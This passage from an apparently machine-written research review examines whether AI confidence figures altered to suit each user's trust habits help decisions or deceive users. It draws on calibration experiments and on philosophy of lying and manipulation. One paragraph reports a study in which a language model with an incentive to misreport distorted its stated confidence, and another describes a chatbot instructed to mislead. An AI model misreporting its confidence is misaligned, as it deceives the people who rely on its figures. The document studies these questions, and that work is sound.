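*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports another pattern that a fixed slope does not fit. In the study, 377 people estimated from photographs the probability that someone was over 21, before and after an AI said whether that was more likely than not. The AI gave no confidence figure, so the study did not measure k, but it does test the broader idea that advice shifts a person's belief by a fixed amount in log-odds.

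In a model built on log-odds, a push of one unit would move someone from 50% to 73%, but from 5% only to 13%. Real people instead moved most when the AI contradicted a view they were nearly sure of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Two other models predicted people's average responses better. People also differed in how sure they had to be before agreement from the AI stopped affecting them. A program that used only Boyd's average response could therefore overcorrect when the AI disagreed with Boyd and undercorrect when it agreed.

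The slope may also change once the display changes, because people can learn to reinterpret the figures they see, as the next section discusses. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's displayed confidence, and this shift could last after the AI was gone. Raising the figure for Boyd could therefore change how sure Boyd is of diagnoses made without the AI.

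### What the user knows and the AI doesn't

Even a perfect estimate of k is not enough when the user has information that the AI lacks. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that a person who sensibly gives more weight to higher confidence figures can be unable to make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated AI. For example, the AI's figures can be right on average across all patients but wrong for the patients a particular doctor has doubts about.

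Suppose the AI suggests pneumonia for 200 patients, with 60% confidence for half of them and 80% for the other half. Boyd also examines each patient. The table shows how many turn out to have pneumonia.

| Boyd's examination | AI's confidence 60% | AI's confidence 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests pneumonia | 33 of 50 (66%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Raises doubts | 27 of 50 (54%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

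The AI is calibrated, and Boyd's examination is informative. But when Boyd doubts the diagnosis, pneumonia is less likely if the AI's confidence is 80% than if it is 60%. This could happen if the AI sometimes mistakes an old lung scar for an infection and becomes very confident. Boyd knows about the scar, so doubts about an 80% diagnosis are often well founded, while doubts about a 60% diagnosis tend to be vaguer.

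If Boyd should treat whenever pneumonia is more likely than not, the best policy for the doubtful patients is to treat those marked 60% but not those marked 80%. Few doctors would think of doing that. Dividing by k can't solve the problem, because for any positive k the figure for the 80% patients is still higher than for the 60% patients.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose making the AI's figures "human-aligned", which means that the outcome never becomes less likely when the AI's confidence, the user's confidence or both go up. One way to do this is to calibrate the figures separately for each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the example, Boyd would first record a judgement. If it suggested pneumonia, the system would show 66% instead of 60% and 90% instead of 80%. If it raised doubts, the system would show 54% and 40% instead. Boyd could then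 make the best decision by treating whenever the figure was above 50%.

These figures depend on Boyd's judgement of this patient, not how Boyd usually responds to advice. They also remain calibrated, so correcting for hidden knowledge does not require a false figure. But Boyd needs to understand that the new figure already takes the examination into account. If Boyd saw 54% and lowered it again because of the same doubts, Boyd might wrongly decide not to treat.

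Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for misalignment in the 2022 researchers' public data, using 15,063 answers from 471 Americans on the same four tasks. The AI's figures were almost perfectly aligned with people's confidence on the city photographs and least aligned on the census task. The city task was also the only one where people with AI advice distinguished the options better than the AI's figures alone. The result fits the theory, but the four tasks differ in many other ways, and the two researchers advised caution about their conclusions.

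Nalisnick and colleagues show how hard it is for a system to account for knowledge it cannot observe. They studied programs that combine a person's answer with an AI's prediction, and programs that choose which of the two should decide. A single answer from Boyd does not show how strong his evidence is, so a program that combines it with the AI's figure loses some of what Boyd knows. In a simulation, the human and the AI had different information and each was calibrated on its own, but the combined prediction was wrong by about 14 percentage points on average when the researchers checked it separately for each level of the human's information.

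Nalisnick and colleagues also found that choosing who should decide becomes harder as the person becomes more expert, and that choosing perfectly can be impossible when the person relies on information the system doesn't have. They did not study altered displays, but a system that raises a confidence figure to overcome Boyd's scepticism has a similar problem. It can learn that Boyd is usually too sceptical, but it can't determine from the patient's record alone whether Boyd has a good reason this time.

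### The nearest experiments

No published experiment appears to have adjusted the AI's confidence figure to each user's own reliance habits. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) came closest, with a card game that adjusted the figure to how confident each player had just said they were.

In each of 24 rounds, people saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The computer drew one card from the whole pile, and people guessed its colour and said how likely it was to be red. They then saw a calibrated AI's estimate and could change their guess. The researchers controlled how well people's confidence aligned with the AI's by biasing which cards people saw.

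The researchers used data from 302 people in the worst-aligned version of the game to fit a rule for correcting the AI's figures at each level of human confidence. About 100 other people then played with the corrected figures. The worst violation of alignment fell from 20 percentage points to 12, and people chose the more likely colour about 2 percentage points more often than a similar group who saw the original figures. The evidence for this gain was strong when people's first guess had been the better one, but weak otherwise.

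Two people could see different figures for the same pile only if they had stated different levels of confidence. The same rule applied to everyone, with no estimate of any individual's k. The experiment therefore supports taking account of what people know about a particular case, but it doesn't test whether correcting a personal habit works.

Better alignment might help over a longer period by making the AI easier to learn to use. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) compares what a learner has to work out with and without alignment. If a doctor has four levels of confidence and the AI can show ten figures, there are 40 combinations, and without alignment the doctor may have to learn the best decision for each one. With perfect alignment, the doctor only has to learn four cut-offs, one for each level of their own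 confidence, and should act whenever the AI's figure is above the cut-off for their level.

With H levels of human confidence, B possible AI figures and T decisions, the total loss from mistakes while learning can grow at least as fast as √(H × B × T) if there is no alignment. With perfect alignment, a simple learning program can keep the loss to about √(H × T × log T), regardless of the number of figures. When the researchers ran learning programs on data from two earlier experiments, they found that assuming perfect alignment could still help when alignment was only approximate. They did not test whether people learn faster too.

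A system can also adapt to how one person responds to confidence without changing the figure. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, designed an adviser that estimates how likely each expert is to accept advice that contradicts them, given the expert's confidence and the AI's. It offers this advice only when the expected improvement is worth the time the expert would spend considering it. If Boyd almost never accepts advice given with 60% confidence, the adviser might withhold that advice instead of raising the displayed figure to 80%. The design did better than others in tests that combined real data with simulated behaviour, but those tests don't show how real experts would respond.

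To test per-user figures properly, researchers would need to compare them with the unaltered figure and with the best single adjustment for everyone. They could also give some people a correction fitted to someone else, as Swaroop and colleagues did with their advice policies. If Boyd did as well with another person's k, the benefit would have come from changing the figure, not from fitting the change to him.

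## How users learn from an altered confidence figure

Showing Boyd 91% when the AI's confidence in a diagnosis is 80% works only while he keeps reading the figures as he did before. He may start to discount them if he notices that they are too high. Even if he doesn't notice, they may change how sure he is of his own diagnoses.

### Noticing a distorted figure

People rarely notice a modest distortion by themselves. In the 2024 experiment on miscalibrated confidence, an overconfident AI identified American cities from photographs with 70% accuracy but an average confidence of 80%. After ten photographs, the researchers asked people whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. About a quarter chose "overconfident", fewer than the third expected from guessing.

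They had little evidence of the AI's accuracy, because nobody had told them which answers were right. Even with that information, ten photographs would have been too few to judge it. An AI that was right 80% of the time would get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Reliably telling 70% accuracy from 80% takes more than 100 answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people at the start how well calibrated their AI was and gave them the correct answers to the ten practice photographs. Most people then recognised the problem. They followed 32% of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, compared with 41% among people without this help. But they also rejected more of its correct advice, so the help did not significantly change how much they gained from using the AI. Their accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points, while people with a well-calibrated AI gained about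 12.5.

The help also reduced people's trust by more than the facts justified. People who knew their AI was overconfident or underconfident reasonably trusted its confidence figures less, but they also trusted its answers less, even though every version of the AI was right equally often. The wording may have contributed, because the researchers explained overconfidence with the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. Boyd already doubts the AI, so he could trust it less than before if he learned that his figures were too high.

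People judging an adviser without help need to see the correct answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. When they did not learn the answer, the rates were 38% and 48%. These chatbots gave arguments rather than confidence figures, but an adviser that is always wrong should be far easier to spot than one that shows 91% confidence instead of 80%.

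People also had trouble working out why the advice was bad. In the first experiment, those who had used the consistently wrong chatbot knew it was often wrong, but they thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely, although Jones and colleagues had instructed it to mislead them. Boyd might likewise notice that his figures were too high and blame a poor AI.

### Learning to correct for it

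With enough feedback, people can learn to reinterpret confidence figures. In the experiment described in *Learning to Trust*, 200 people watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI picked as having the most dots, and judged whether the AI was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. People found out after each of the 50 rounds whether they had judged correctly. The AI was right half the time, and each person saw one of four patterns of confidence.

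| Confidence pattern | Accuracy, first 10 rounds | Accuracy, last 10 rounds | Baseline trust, start to end | Response slope at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% | 0.61 to 0.27 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% | 0.62 to −1.9 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% | 0.57 to 2.5 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% | 0.60 to 0.45 | −1.2 |

The last two columns come from a model of how people learned. It combines the response slope k with a second number, b, for baseline trust:

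L(user's belief) = b + k × L(displayed confidence)

After each round, the model subtracts the person's belief from the outcome, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. It multiplies this error by a learning rate and adds the result to b. It updates k in the same way, with a separate learning rate, but also multiplies the error by the log-odds of the displayed confidence.

Suppose someone using the overconfident AI starts with b and k both at 0.6. When the AI shows 80% confidence, they believe it is 81% likely to be right. If it is wrong, the error is −0.81. The learning rates for this group after a wrong answer were 0.46 for b and 0.05 for k, so b drops to 0.23 and k to 0.54. The next time this person sees 80%, they believe the AI is 73% likely to be right.

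People using the overconfident AI lowered their baseline trust faster after errors than they raised it after correct answers (a rate of 0.29). With the underconfident AI, baseline trust changed faster after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). Both groups learned most from the outcomes that best exposed the distortion in the AI's stated confidence.

Many people struggled with reversed confidence. In that group, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, the average slope among that 44% was almost zero, so they had stopped using the figure without discovering that it was reversed. Those who discovered this had a learning rate for k of 0.50 after the AI's errors, compared with 0.015 for those who didn't.

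A display tailored by dividing by k never reverses the order of the figures, so it belongs with the patterns that most people learned. But the figures in this experiment were much easier to decode than Boyd's would be. The experiment's settings imply that the overconfident AI was right about 95% of the time when it showed 80%, and about 26% of the time when it showed 70%, so people could do well by finding a single cut-off between the two. Even the standard AI was not calibrated in the usual sense, because its 60% answers were right about 96% of the time. Boyd would have to learn that a displayed 91% means 80%, and he would need the results of about 60 diagnoses marked 91% to be reasonably sure that they were right less than 91% of the time.

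The experiment also shows a problem with measuring only the slope. People started with average slopes between 0.45 and 0.65, close to Boyd's 0.6, but their baseline trust offset the low slopes. As in the example above, a typical person shown 80% at the start would have believed about the right figure. A system that estimated only k would have shown that person 91%, and they would have believed 88%.

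### When the system and the user keep adjusting

If Boyd learns to discount his figures, the system may raise them again. At first, his slope is 0.6, and the system shows him 91% so that he believes 80%. Suppose he then finds that diagnoses marked 91% are right only 80% of the time, and discounts the figures by a further factor of 0.6. His slope is now 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. When he sees 91%, he believes 70%, the same as before the system changed the figure.

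To bring his belief back to 80%, the system has to divide the log-odds of 80% by 0.36, which gives log-odds of 3.85, or about 98%. The same thing can happen in the other direction to Ames, whose slope is 1.5. Ames finds that diagnoses marked 72% are right 80% of the time and starts giving the figures even more weight.

| Further adjustments by the user | Boyd's slope | Boyd sees | Ames's slope | Ames sees |
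|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 91% | 1.5 | 72% |
| One | 0.36 | 98% | 2.25 | 65% |
| Two | 0.22 | 99.8% | 3.4 | 60% |

Boyd's figures soon become useless. After his first adjustment, the system would have to show a 90% diagnosis as 99.8%. If the screen used whole numbers, it would round this to 100%, and Boyd could no longer tell the diagnosis from one the AI was even surer of.

This escalation assumes that Boyd keeps his old scepticism and adds the new discount to it. He learns that 91% really means 80%, and then doubts the 80% as much as he always did. If he instead compares his own beliefs with the outcomes, he has no reason to change, because he believed these diagnoses were 80% likely to be right and 80% of them were. The model in *Learning to Trust* works this way, updating on the gap between the outcome and the person's belief. With equal learning rates for right and wrong answers,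 these gaps would cancel out on average and Boyd's slope would stay at 0.6.

The assumption is more plausible if Boyd learns of the distortion from someone else, perhaps by comparing screens with Ames. He would then know that the figures were too high without checking whether his own beliefs were too high. In the 2024 experiment, the people who learned that their AI was overconfident were in a similar position, and they rejected more of its good advice.

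Escalation also requires feedback and a system that keeps updating its estimate of k. If Boyd never learns how his patients turned out, he probably won't discount the figures, but he also won't discover errors in the system's estimate of k. If the system estimates k once and then leaves the display alone, his new discount cancels the correction. The system still has to update its estimate, because tailoring can change a user's habits, as it may have done in the alien-patient puzzles.

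Even without escalation, Boyd may be worse prepared for other systems. Discounting the figures is now correct on his own screen, so experience gives him no reason to stop. If he moves to a hospital with an unaltered display, he will still read 80% as 70%.

### Changes in the user's own confidence

An altered figure can also affect people's confidence in their own answers, because that confidence tends to drift towards the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues measured this drift in 270 people, who answered 120 questions about strangers' incomes, the first 40 alone, the next 40 with an AI and the last 40 alone. The AI was right on 80% of its questions, and its confidence averaged just over 80%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

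The drift was strongest while people worked with the AI and only partly wore off afterwards. It did not differ significantly with how they worked with the AI, and it occurred even when the AI made the decisions and people only watched. Among those who used the AI as an adviser, confidence in the first answer differed from the AI's average confidence by about 8 percentage points, and confidence in the final answer by 3.

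During the second stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its figure took their confidence further from their actual accuracy. Only 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and for them the same shift was an improvement. At the start, more confident people were also slightly more accurate (r = 0.17), but this link had disappeared by the last stage.

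When people received feedback on each answer, their confidence drifted less toward the AI's, and in the last stage it was not significantly closer than at the start. The study had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice may explain some of the change. However, a few people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident, which a general rise in confidence from practice would not explain.

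This drift could work against the tailoring. Raising the figures for Boyd is supposed to make him accept more advice, but it could also make him surer of his own diagnoses and so more likely to reject it. Lowering them for Ames could make Ames less sure of diagnoses made alone and so more dependent on the AI. Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident people with a less confident AI to improve their judgement of themselves. If Boyd rejects advice because he is overconfident, following that suggestion would mean showing him lower figures, whereas the correction based on his response slope raises them.

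### Today's decision and tomorrow's judgement

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, published in November 2026, tested whether a less confident AI can teach people to be better calibrated. In the experiment, 300 novices estimated from images the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 images and saw the correct answer after each. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each, and finally judged 180 with neither feedback nor AI.

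The AI was right about 94% of the time, and the researchers displayed its predictions in three ways. One group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy because it had learned from human probability judgements. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were at most 10% or at least 90% for more than four-fifths of the images. A control group saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

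Of the three groups, only the one shown the cautious, miscalibrated display became better calibrated when later working alone. That group's mean squared calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, so the typical gap between stated probability and true frequency shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. According to the researchers' fitted curves, when people in this group called a cell 90% likely to be a blast, it was one about 68% of the time before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards.

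The cautious display worked because it suited learners who were too sure of their estimates. They classified about 70% of cells correctly at the start, yet almost half of all their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. An AI that is right 94% of the time should usually be very sure, but a novice who copies its certainty will be overconfident.

People in the cautious group learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells deserved more doubt. Their accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, about the same as in the other groups. After a statistical correction for overall certainty, their estimates contained no more information about the cells than the control group's. The learning took place within one session, so the benefit may not last. Everyone in a group also saw the same kind of display, whereas a tailored version would show a novice cautious figures at first and greater certainty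 as the person's accuracy improved.

This creates a conflict between helping with the current decision and improving later ones. A novice who has the AI's prediction for a cell should nearly always accept it, and a confident display encourages that. In the 2022 study of adjusted figures, raising an accurate AI's confidence improved people's decisions while they had its advice. The blood-cell experiment suggests that a cautious display is better for the decisions people later make without the AI. We don't know how much the cautious display would have worsened assisted decisions, because people could not change their answers after seeing the AI's prediction.

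The choice between a cautious and a calibrated display depends on whether the person will need to work alone. A student who has to pass an unaided exam has more to gain from the cautious display than a technician who will always have the AI. Showing cautious figures in training sessions and calibrated ones for real patients would avoid much of the conflict between the two. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects secretly misreporting the AI's confidence. It says the calibrated figure should remain available and any figure altered for teaching should be clearly labeled.

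### Training people's own confidence

Another approach is to leave the AI's figure alone and teach people to judge their own answers better. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of doing this in *Are You Really Sure?*, with 241 people who predicted incomes without an AI. Before stating their confidence, one group had to say what might favour the opposite answer and why they might be wrong. Another group could bet up to ten coins on each answer. The third group practised on 20 questions beforehand, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether their confidence had been too high or too low. This group also saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy.

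All three methods improved accuracy compared with no training. Considering the opposite and practising with feedback also improved calibration, but betting did not improve it significantly. People found considering the opposite more mentally demanding than the other methods. People with no training had the worst calibration, but they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than either of the groups with improved calibration rated theirs.

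Ma and colleagues then tested the practice sessions with 117 people who went on to use an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who had practised were more accurate before and after seeing its advice. Their under-reliance score was lower, but their over-reliance score did not change significantly.

The practised group's lower under-reliance score may not mean that they used the AI better. The researchers used the older scoring method, which gives lower scores to people who make fewer mistakes on their own. On questions where people first disagreed with the AI, the practised group was not significantly more accurate than the other group. They had seen the correct answers to 20 extra income questions, which may have taught them as much about incomes as about their own confidence. Their first answers were right 78% of the time, already better than the AI, and its advice did not significantly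 improve their accuracy.

Practice did make people more likely to settle disagreements with the AI by choosing whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. This reduced their errors when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but increased them when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend making sure the AI is calibrated before training its users.

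For the same reason, this training does not combine well with altered figures. Suppose Boyd has learned to judge his own accuracy and is 85% sure of a diagnosis, while the AI is 80% sure of another that rules his out. If both are usually right as often as they claim, Boyd has the better record and should normally keep his answer. But if the system still raises the AI's figure to 91% to overcome his old scepticism, he will compare 91% with 85% and switch.

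## When a tailored display deceives the user

If Boyd switches because his screen shows 91%, and later learns that the AI's own estimate was 80%, he may well feel that the system lied to him. Its designers could reply that they chose 91% so that he would end up believing 80%. Who is right depends on what counts as a lie, and on what can be wrong with a display that contains none.

### Lying, deceiving and manipulating

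According to the most widely accepted definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie is a statement made to another person that the speaker believes is false and intends that person to believe. It is still a lie if nobody believes it.

A rival definition of lying requires only that the speaker intend to mislead the hearer about what the speaker believes. Suppose a crime boss tells a henchman, whom he secretly knows to be an informer, that there are no informers in the organisation. The boss can't expect the henchman to believe this, but he wants the henchman to think that the boss believes it. His statement is a lie under the rival definition but not under the standard one.

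To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a belief that one knows or thinks is false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires success. It does not require a false statement. In a standard example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him without lying, by what philosophers call a palter.

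Manipulation has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups. Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by being hidden from them. Others see it as trickery, which can produce unwarranted suspicion or guilt as well as false beliefs. Still others include pressure that falls short of coercion, as when a doctor makes it clear to a patient that the doctor will be upset if they refuse a drug.

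Even if a program has no beliefs or intentions, people can lie through machines, for example by typing false answers into a cash machine. Any judgment about deception should therefore be about the designers, who know how the display works.

### Five changes to a display

| Change | Lie? | Deception? | Manipulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a true explanation | No | If the selection misleads | If chosen only for its effect on trust |
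| Withholding advice | No | If the gap suggests that the AI has no answer | If hidden |
| Forcing a pause | No | No | If it makes one answer harder to choose |
| Changing the figure | Depends on the definition | Often, about the AI's estimate | If hidden |
| Giving a false cue | Usually | If the user believes it | Usually |

A true explanation can still give a lopsided view of the evidence. The program shows Ames reasons for doubt and Boyd reasons for confidence, based on each doctor's trust rather than on the patient. If Boyd takes his note for a balanced summary, he will overestimate the evidence for pneumonia, and designers who counted on that mistake have used true statements to deceive him. Labelling the note as the case for one diagnosis would help.

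Leaving the confidence figure unaltered also helps to avoid deceiving the user. When Srinivasan and Thomason used a real language model, a counter-explanation could come from the one answer in ten that disagreed with the rest. The user would also have seen a confidence of 90%, and so could tell that the disagreement was small. A system that altered the figure too would remove this check.

Withholding advice involves no statement, so by the standard definition it can't be a lie. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be deception. Some say that hiding part of a newspaper to stop someone learning about an earthquake deceives that person. Others say that it only keeps them ignorant, without giving them a false belief. A blank space on Ames's screen creates a false belief if Ames thinks that the AI always shows an answer when it has one, but not if Ames knows that the system sometimes holds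 advice back. A message saying that no recommendation was available would be false.

A forced pause is the easiest case to defend. The ten-second pause for high-trust users was visible, and it applied whichever answer they chose. A pause that applied only to people who wanted to accept the AI's answer would push them towards their own answer instead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls deliberate obstacles of that kind "sludge".

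### False cues in two experiments

In the same experiments, low-trust users saw a message that the AI was thinking, although it did no extra reasoning. Srinivasan and Thomason hoped users would believe the AI was reasoning more deeply and that this would correct their low trust. The message fits the standard definition of a lie, because the researchers knew it was false and wanted users to believe it.

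The message could have had its intended effect only on people it deceived. Software shows such messages all the time, and some users may read them as "please wait". For those users the message wouldn't be a lie, just as a servant who tells a visitor that "Madam is not at home" isn't lying if both understand that she doesn't want company. But they would also have had no reason to trust the AI more. The message did little to improve users' decisions.

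Srinivasan and Thomason say in their ethics statement that they do not condone manipulating users by misrepresenting the AI's beliefs. Strictly speaking, the message misrepresented the AI's actions rather than its beliefs, but there seems to be little reason why that distinction should matter to a user who took the message literally.

The probe questions that Swaroop and colleagues used are less clear-cut. The AI recommended a medicine that the researchers knew was wrong, but they did not need anyone to believe it, because a probe works as a measurement whether the user follows the advice or rejects it. If the researchers had no preference, the probe is not a lie under the standard definition. It probably is one under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, which says that people lie when they state something they believe to be false in a setting where they vouch for its truth, whatever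 they want the hearer to believe. Giving advice through a decision aid seems to be such a setting.

Deceiving someone requires succeeding, so a probe deceives only the people who fall for it. Ames would usually be deceived, but Boyd hardly ever would be. In the puzzle experiment, the deception lasted at least until the end of the task. The reliance drill that Hunter and colleagues proposed would end it as soon as the doctor tried to send the email.

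### The case against a changed figure

The argument that the designers deceive Boyd by showing him 91% starts from four premises:

1. By showing a confidence figure, the designers tell Boyd how often the AI is right about answers like this one.
2. Their system holds a different estimate.
3. They intend Boyd to believe something because of the figure.
4. Boyd has not agreed to this.

A percentage beside the word "confidence" has a standard meaning, and a doctor has good reason to take it literally. A defender of the display could still deny that the figure is a statement to Boyd. Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest viewing their altered figures as a nudge, a subtle influence that steers people's choices without forcing them. They argue that people may not fully absorb what 70% means and that a different number might help. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* describes a displayed probability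 as both a statement about the AI and an intervention on the person who sees it. But a figure used as an intervention can still be a false statement. The defender's objection would be stronger if the screen showed a green or amber light, which has no such fixed meaning.

It may also be unclear which figure is the system's real estimate. Altering an AI's raw output can make a display more honest, as it did for the overcautious network in the blood-cell experiment. The displayed figure should therefore be compared with the designers' best estimate rather than with the raw output. In Boyd's case the two clearly differ, because the program calculates the 91% from the calibrated 80%.

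Deception is harder to identify when a language model states its own confidence, because an overconfident statement may be an honest mistake. *The Confidence Game* (2026) distinguishes deception from error by using a model calibrated by construction. When the model had an incentive to misreport, it distorted its stated confidence at nearly every level of belief, always in the same direction. A system's reported confidence can therefore differ from its own estimate even if no designer built in the difference.

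One objection to the premise about intention is that the designers care about Boyd's decisions, not his beliefs. Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, fitted their adjustment to people's final answers rather than their beliefs about the AI. A program could also find a misleading display by trial and error, without anyone planning it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation lists several possible views of such systems. We could say that manipulation needs no intention, that these systems don't manipulate, or that they manipulate only in a looser sense. We could also hold the designers responsible if they took too little care over how their system influences people. That last view suits tailored figures well, because their designers can foresee how the influence works. A higher figure would presumably make Boyd readier to accept a diagnosis only because he took it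 as a sign that the diagnosis was more likely to be right.

The designers could say that Boyd has tacitly agreed. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius argued that telling someone a falsehood is not lying if they have consented to it. He thought we could sometimes presume consent when the falsehood benefits the hearer, as when someone comforts a sick friend with an untruth. Boyd wants to make correct diagnoses, so perhaps he would welcome any display that helped him.

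This argument depends on evidence of a benefit, and there is none yet for figures tailored to one user. The argument also applies poorly to Boyd's job. Grotius thought lying was wrong because it violates a person's right to judge freely, and a hospital that pays Boyd to make the final judgement can hardly assume he has given up that right.

Even if all four premises are true, the argument has a gap, because deception requires a false belief and the designers say they are giving Boyd a true one.

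### The translation defence

A word-for-word translation of an idiom can mislead, so a good translator chooses words that give the reader the right idea. The designers could say they do the same for Boyd. Since he reads 80% as 70% and 91% as 80%, the unaltered figure is the one that would mislead him.

Philosophers have considered a similar case, in which a speaker who knows that a hearer distrusts them says something false, expecting the hearer to discount it and arrive at the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying, some writers call this an "altruistic lie", but it isn't a lie by the standard definition because the speaker doesn't intend the hearer to believe the statement. It also isn't deception if the hearer ends up with no false belief.

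Vodrahalli and colleagues come close to this defence when they argue that a perfect model of how one person uses advice would let designers correct exactly for that person's biases. Their own adjustment was not a translation in this sense, because it was the same for everyone. They also acknowledge that the AI in their experiments can mislead users and that their methods are not currently suitable for practical use.

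The rival definition of lying raises a problem even for a perfect correction. Boyd may have a true belief about the patient but falsely believe that the AI's own estimate is 91%. Whether he does depends on why he discounts the figure. If he thinks the display exaggerates the AI's confidence, the exaggerated figure makes that belief true. If he thinks the AI really estimates 91% but is overconfident, he is wrong about the AI, and the designers have misled him. Both versions of Boyd have the same response slope, so the program can't distinguish them.

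A clock set five minutes fast shows another difficulty. Suppose Boyd is always late for work because when his kitchen clock shows 9:00, he acts as if it were 8:55. He sets the clock five minutes fast and now leaves on time, because seeing 9:00 gets him moving even though he knows the clock is wrong. Nobody has deceived him. He can subtract five minutes whenever he needs the exact time, and he can change the clock back.

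Now suppose his wife sets the clock fast without telling him. If Boyd was late because he thought the clock ran fast, he now reads the time correctly. If he believed the clock and dawdled, he now thinks it is 9:00 when it is 8:55, so his wife has deceived him, even though he leaves the house at the same moment in both cases.

A system that learns Boyd's habits from his choices can make the second mistake. He may reject a diagnosis marked 80% because he thinks it is only 70% likely to be right, or because he believes the 80% but wants stronger evidence before he gives up his own diagnosis. Showing 91% corrects his belief in the first case and makes it false in the second. A record of the advice he accepted and rejected is not enough to tell these cases apart, so the translation defence requires evidence of what he believes.

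The secret setting also causes errors when Boyd uses the clock for anything else, such as telling a visitor the time. People also share confidence figures with each other. Suppose the two doctors discuss their patient, and the AI's estimate is 80%, but Ames's screen shows 72% and Boyd's shows 91%.

| Figure quoted | Listener | What the listener believes |
|---|---|---|
| Boyd's 91% | Ames (response slope 1.5) | 97% |
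| Ames's 72% | Boyd (response slope 0.6) | 64% |
| Boyd's 91% | A colleague who takes figures at face value | 91% |

Each figure conveys 80% only to the doctor it was meant for, and neither has a label showing which doctor's scale it uses. The designers could compare the figures to translations, which also depend on their readers, but readers can see which language a text is in. Likewise, 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature, and the letters show how to convert one into the other. If Ames and Boyd compare screens, they will conclude that the AI has made two different estimates for one patient, and they may stop trusting both.

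The defence also requires the designers to keep getting the response slope right. *Learning to Trust* found that people learn to reinterpret distorted figures, so a correction that works today may mislead Boyd next month. Designers who know that their estimates are rough also know that some users will end up with false beliefs. They may not intend to mislead any particular user, but the philosopher Marcia Baron argues that wanting to get people to do something, and being reckless about how one does it, can be enough for manipulation.

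Changing the wording would be a more honest way to tailor the display. The system could tell Boyd that the AI is right in four out of five cases like this one, and tell Ames that it is wrong in one out of five. Both statements are true, and either doctor could repeat them to anyone. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Designers would still have to test whether the new wording changed Boyd's belief enough.

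Choosing the wording for its effect could still be manipulative. Defenders of nudges sometimes say that a surgeon has to put the odds one way or the other, so there is nothing wrong with choosing deliberately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. Giving both doctors both versions, in a different order, would weaken this objection.

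### What consent would have to cover

Boyd's fast clock was harmless when he set it himself, which suggests asking for his agreement to a tailored display. Srinivasan and Thomason encourage designers to tell users that the AI is modelling their trust. That may be enough when the display adds explanations and leaves the confidence figure alone, but not when it alters the figure, because Boyd could know that the system was modelling his trust and still take 91% literally.

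*Nudgeability*, a review of research on when nudges work, uses a stricter standard. It counts a nudge as transparent if people are aware of its presence and purpose, so that they can recognise how and why it would affect their choice. Boyd would therefore have to know that the system raises his figures because he tends to discount them, and roughly by how much. He would also need access to the unaltered figure. Because the system keeps revising its estimate of his response slope, he would have to consent to a rule rather than one fixed change, perhaps with a limit on how far any figure may move.

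But Boyd can't consent for his patients. Many medical ethicists hold that manipulation can make a patient's consent invalid. If Boyd tells a patient that the AI is 91% sure, and the patient agrees to treatment partly for that reason, the patient has relied on a figure adjusted for Boyd's habits. To avoid this, Boyd would have to know the unaltered figure and quote that instead.

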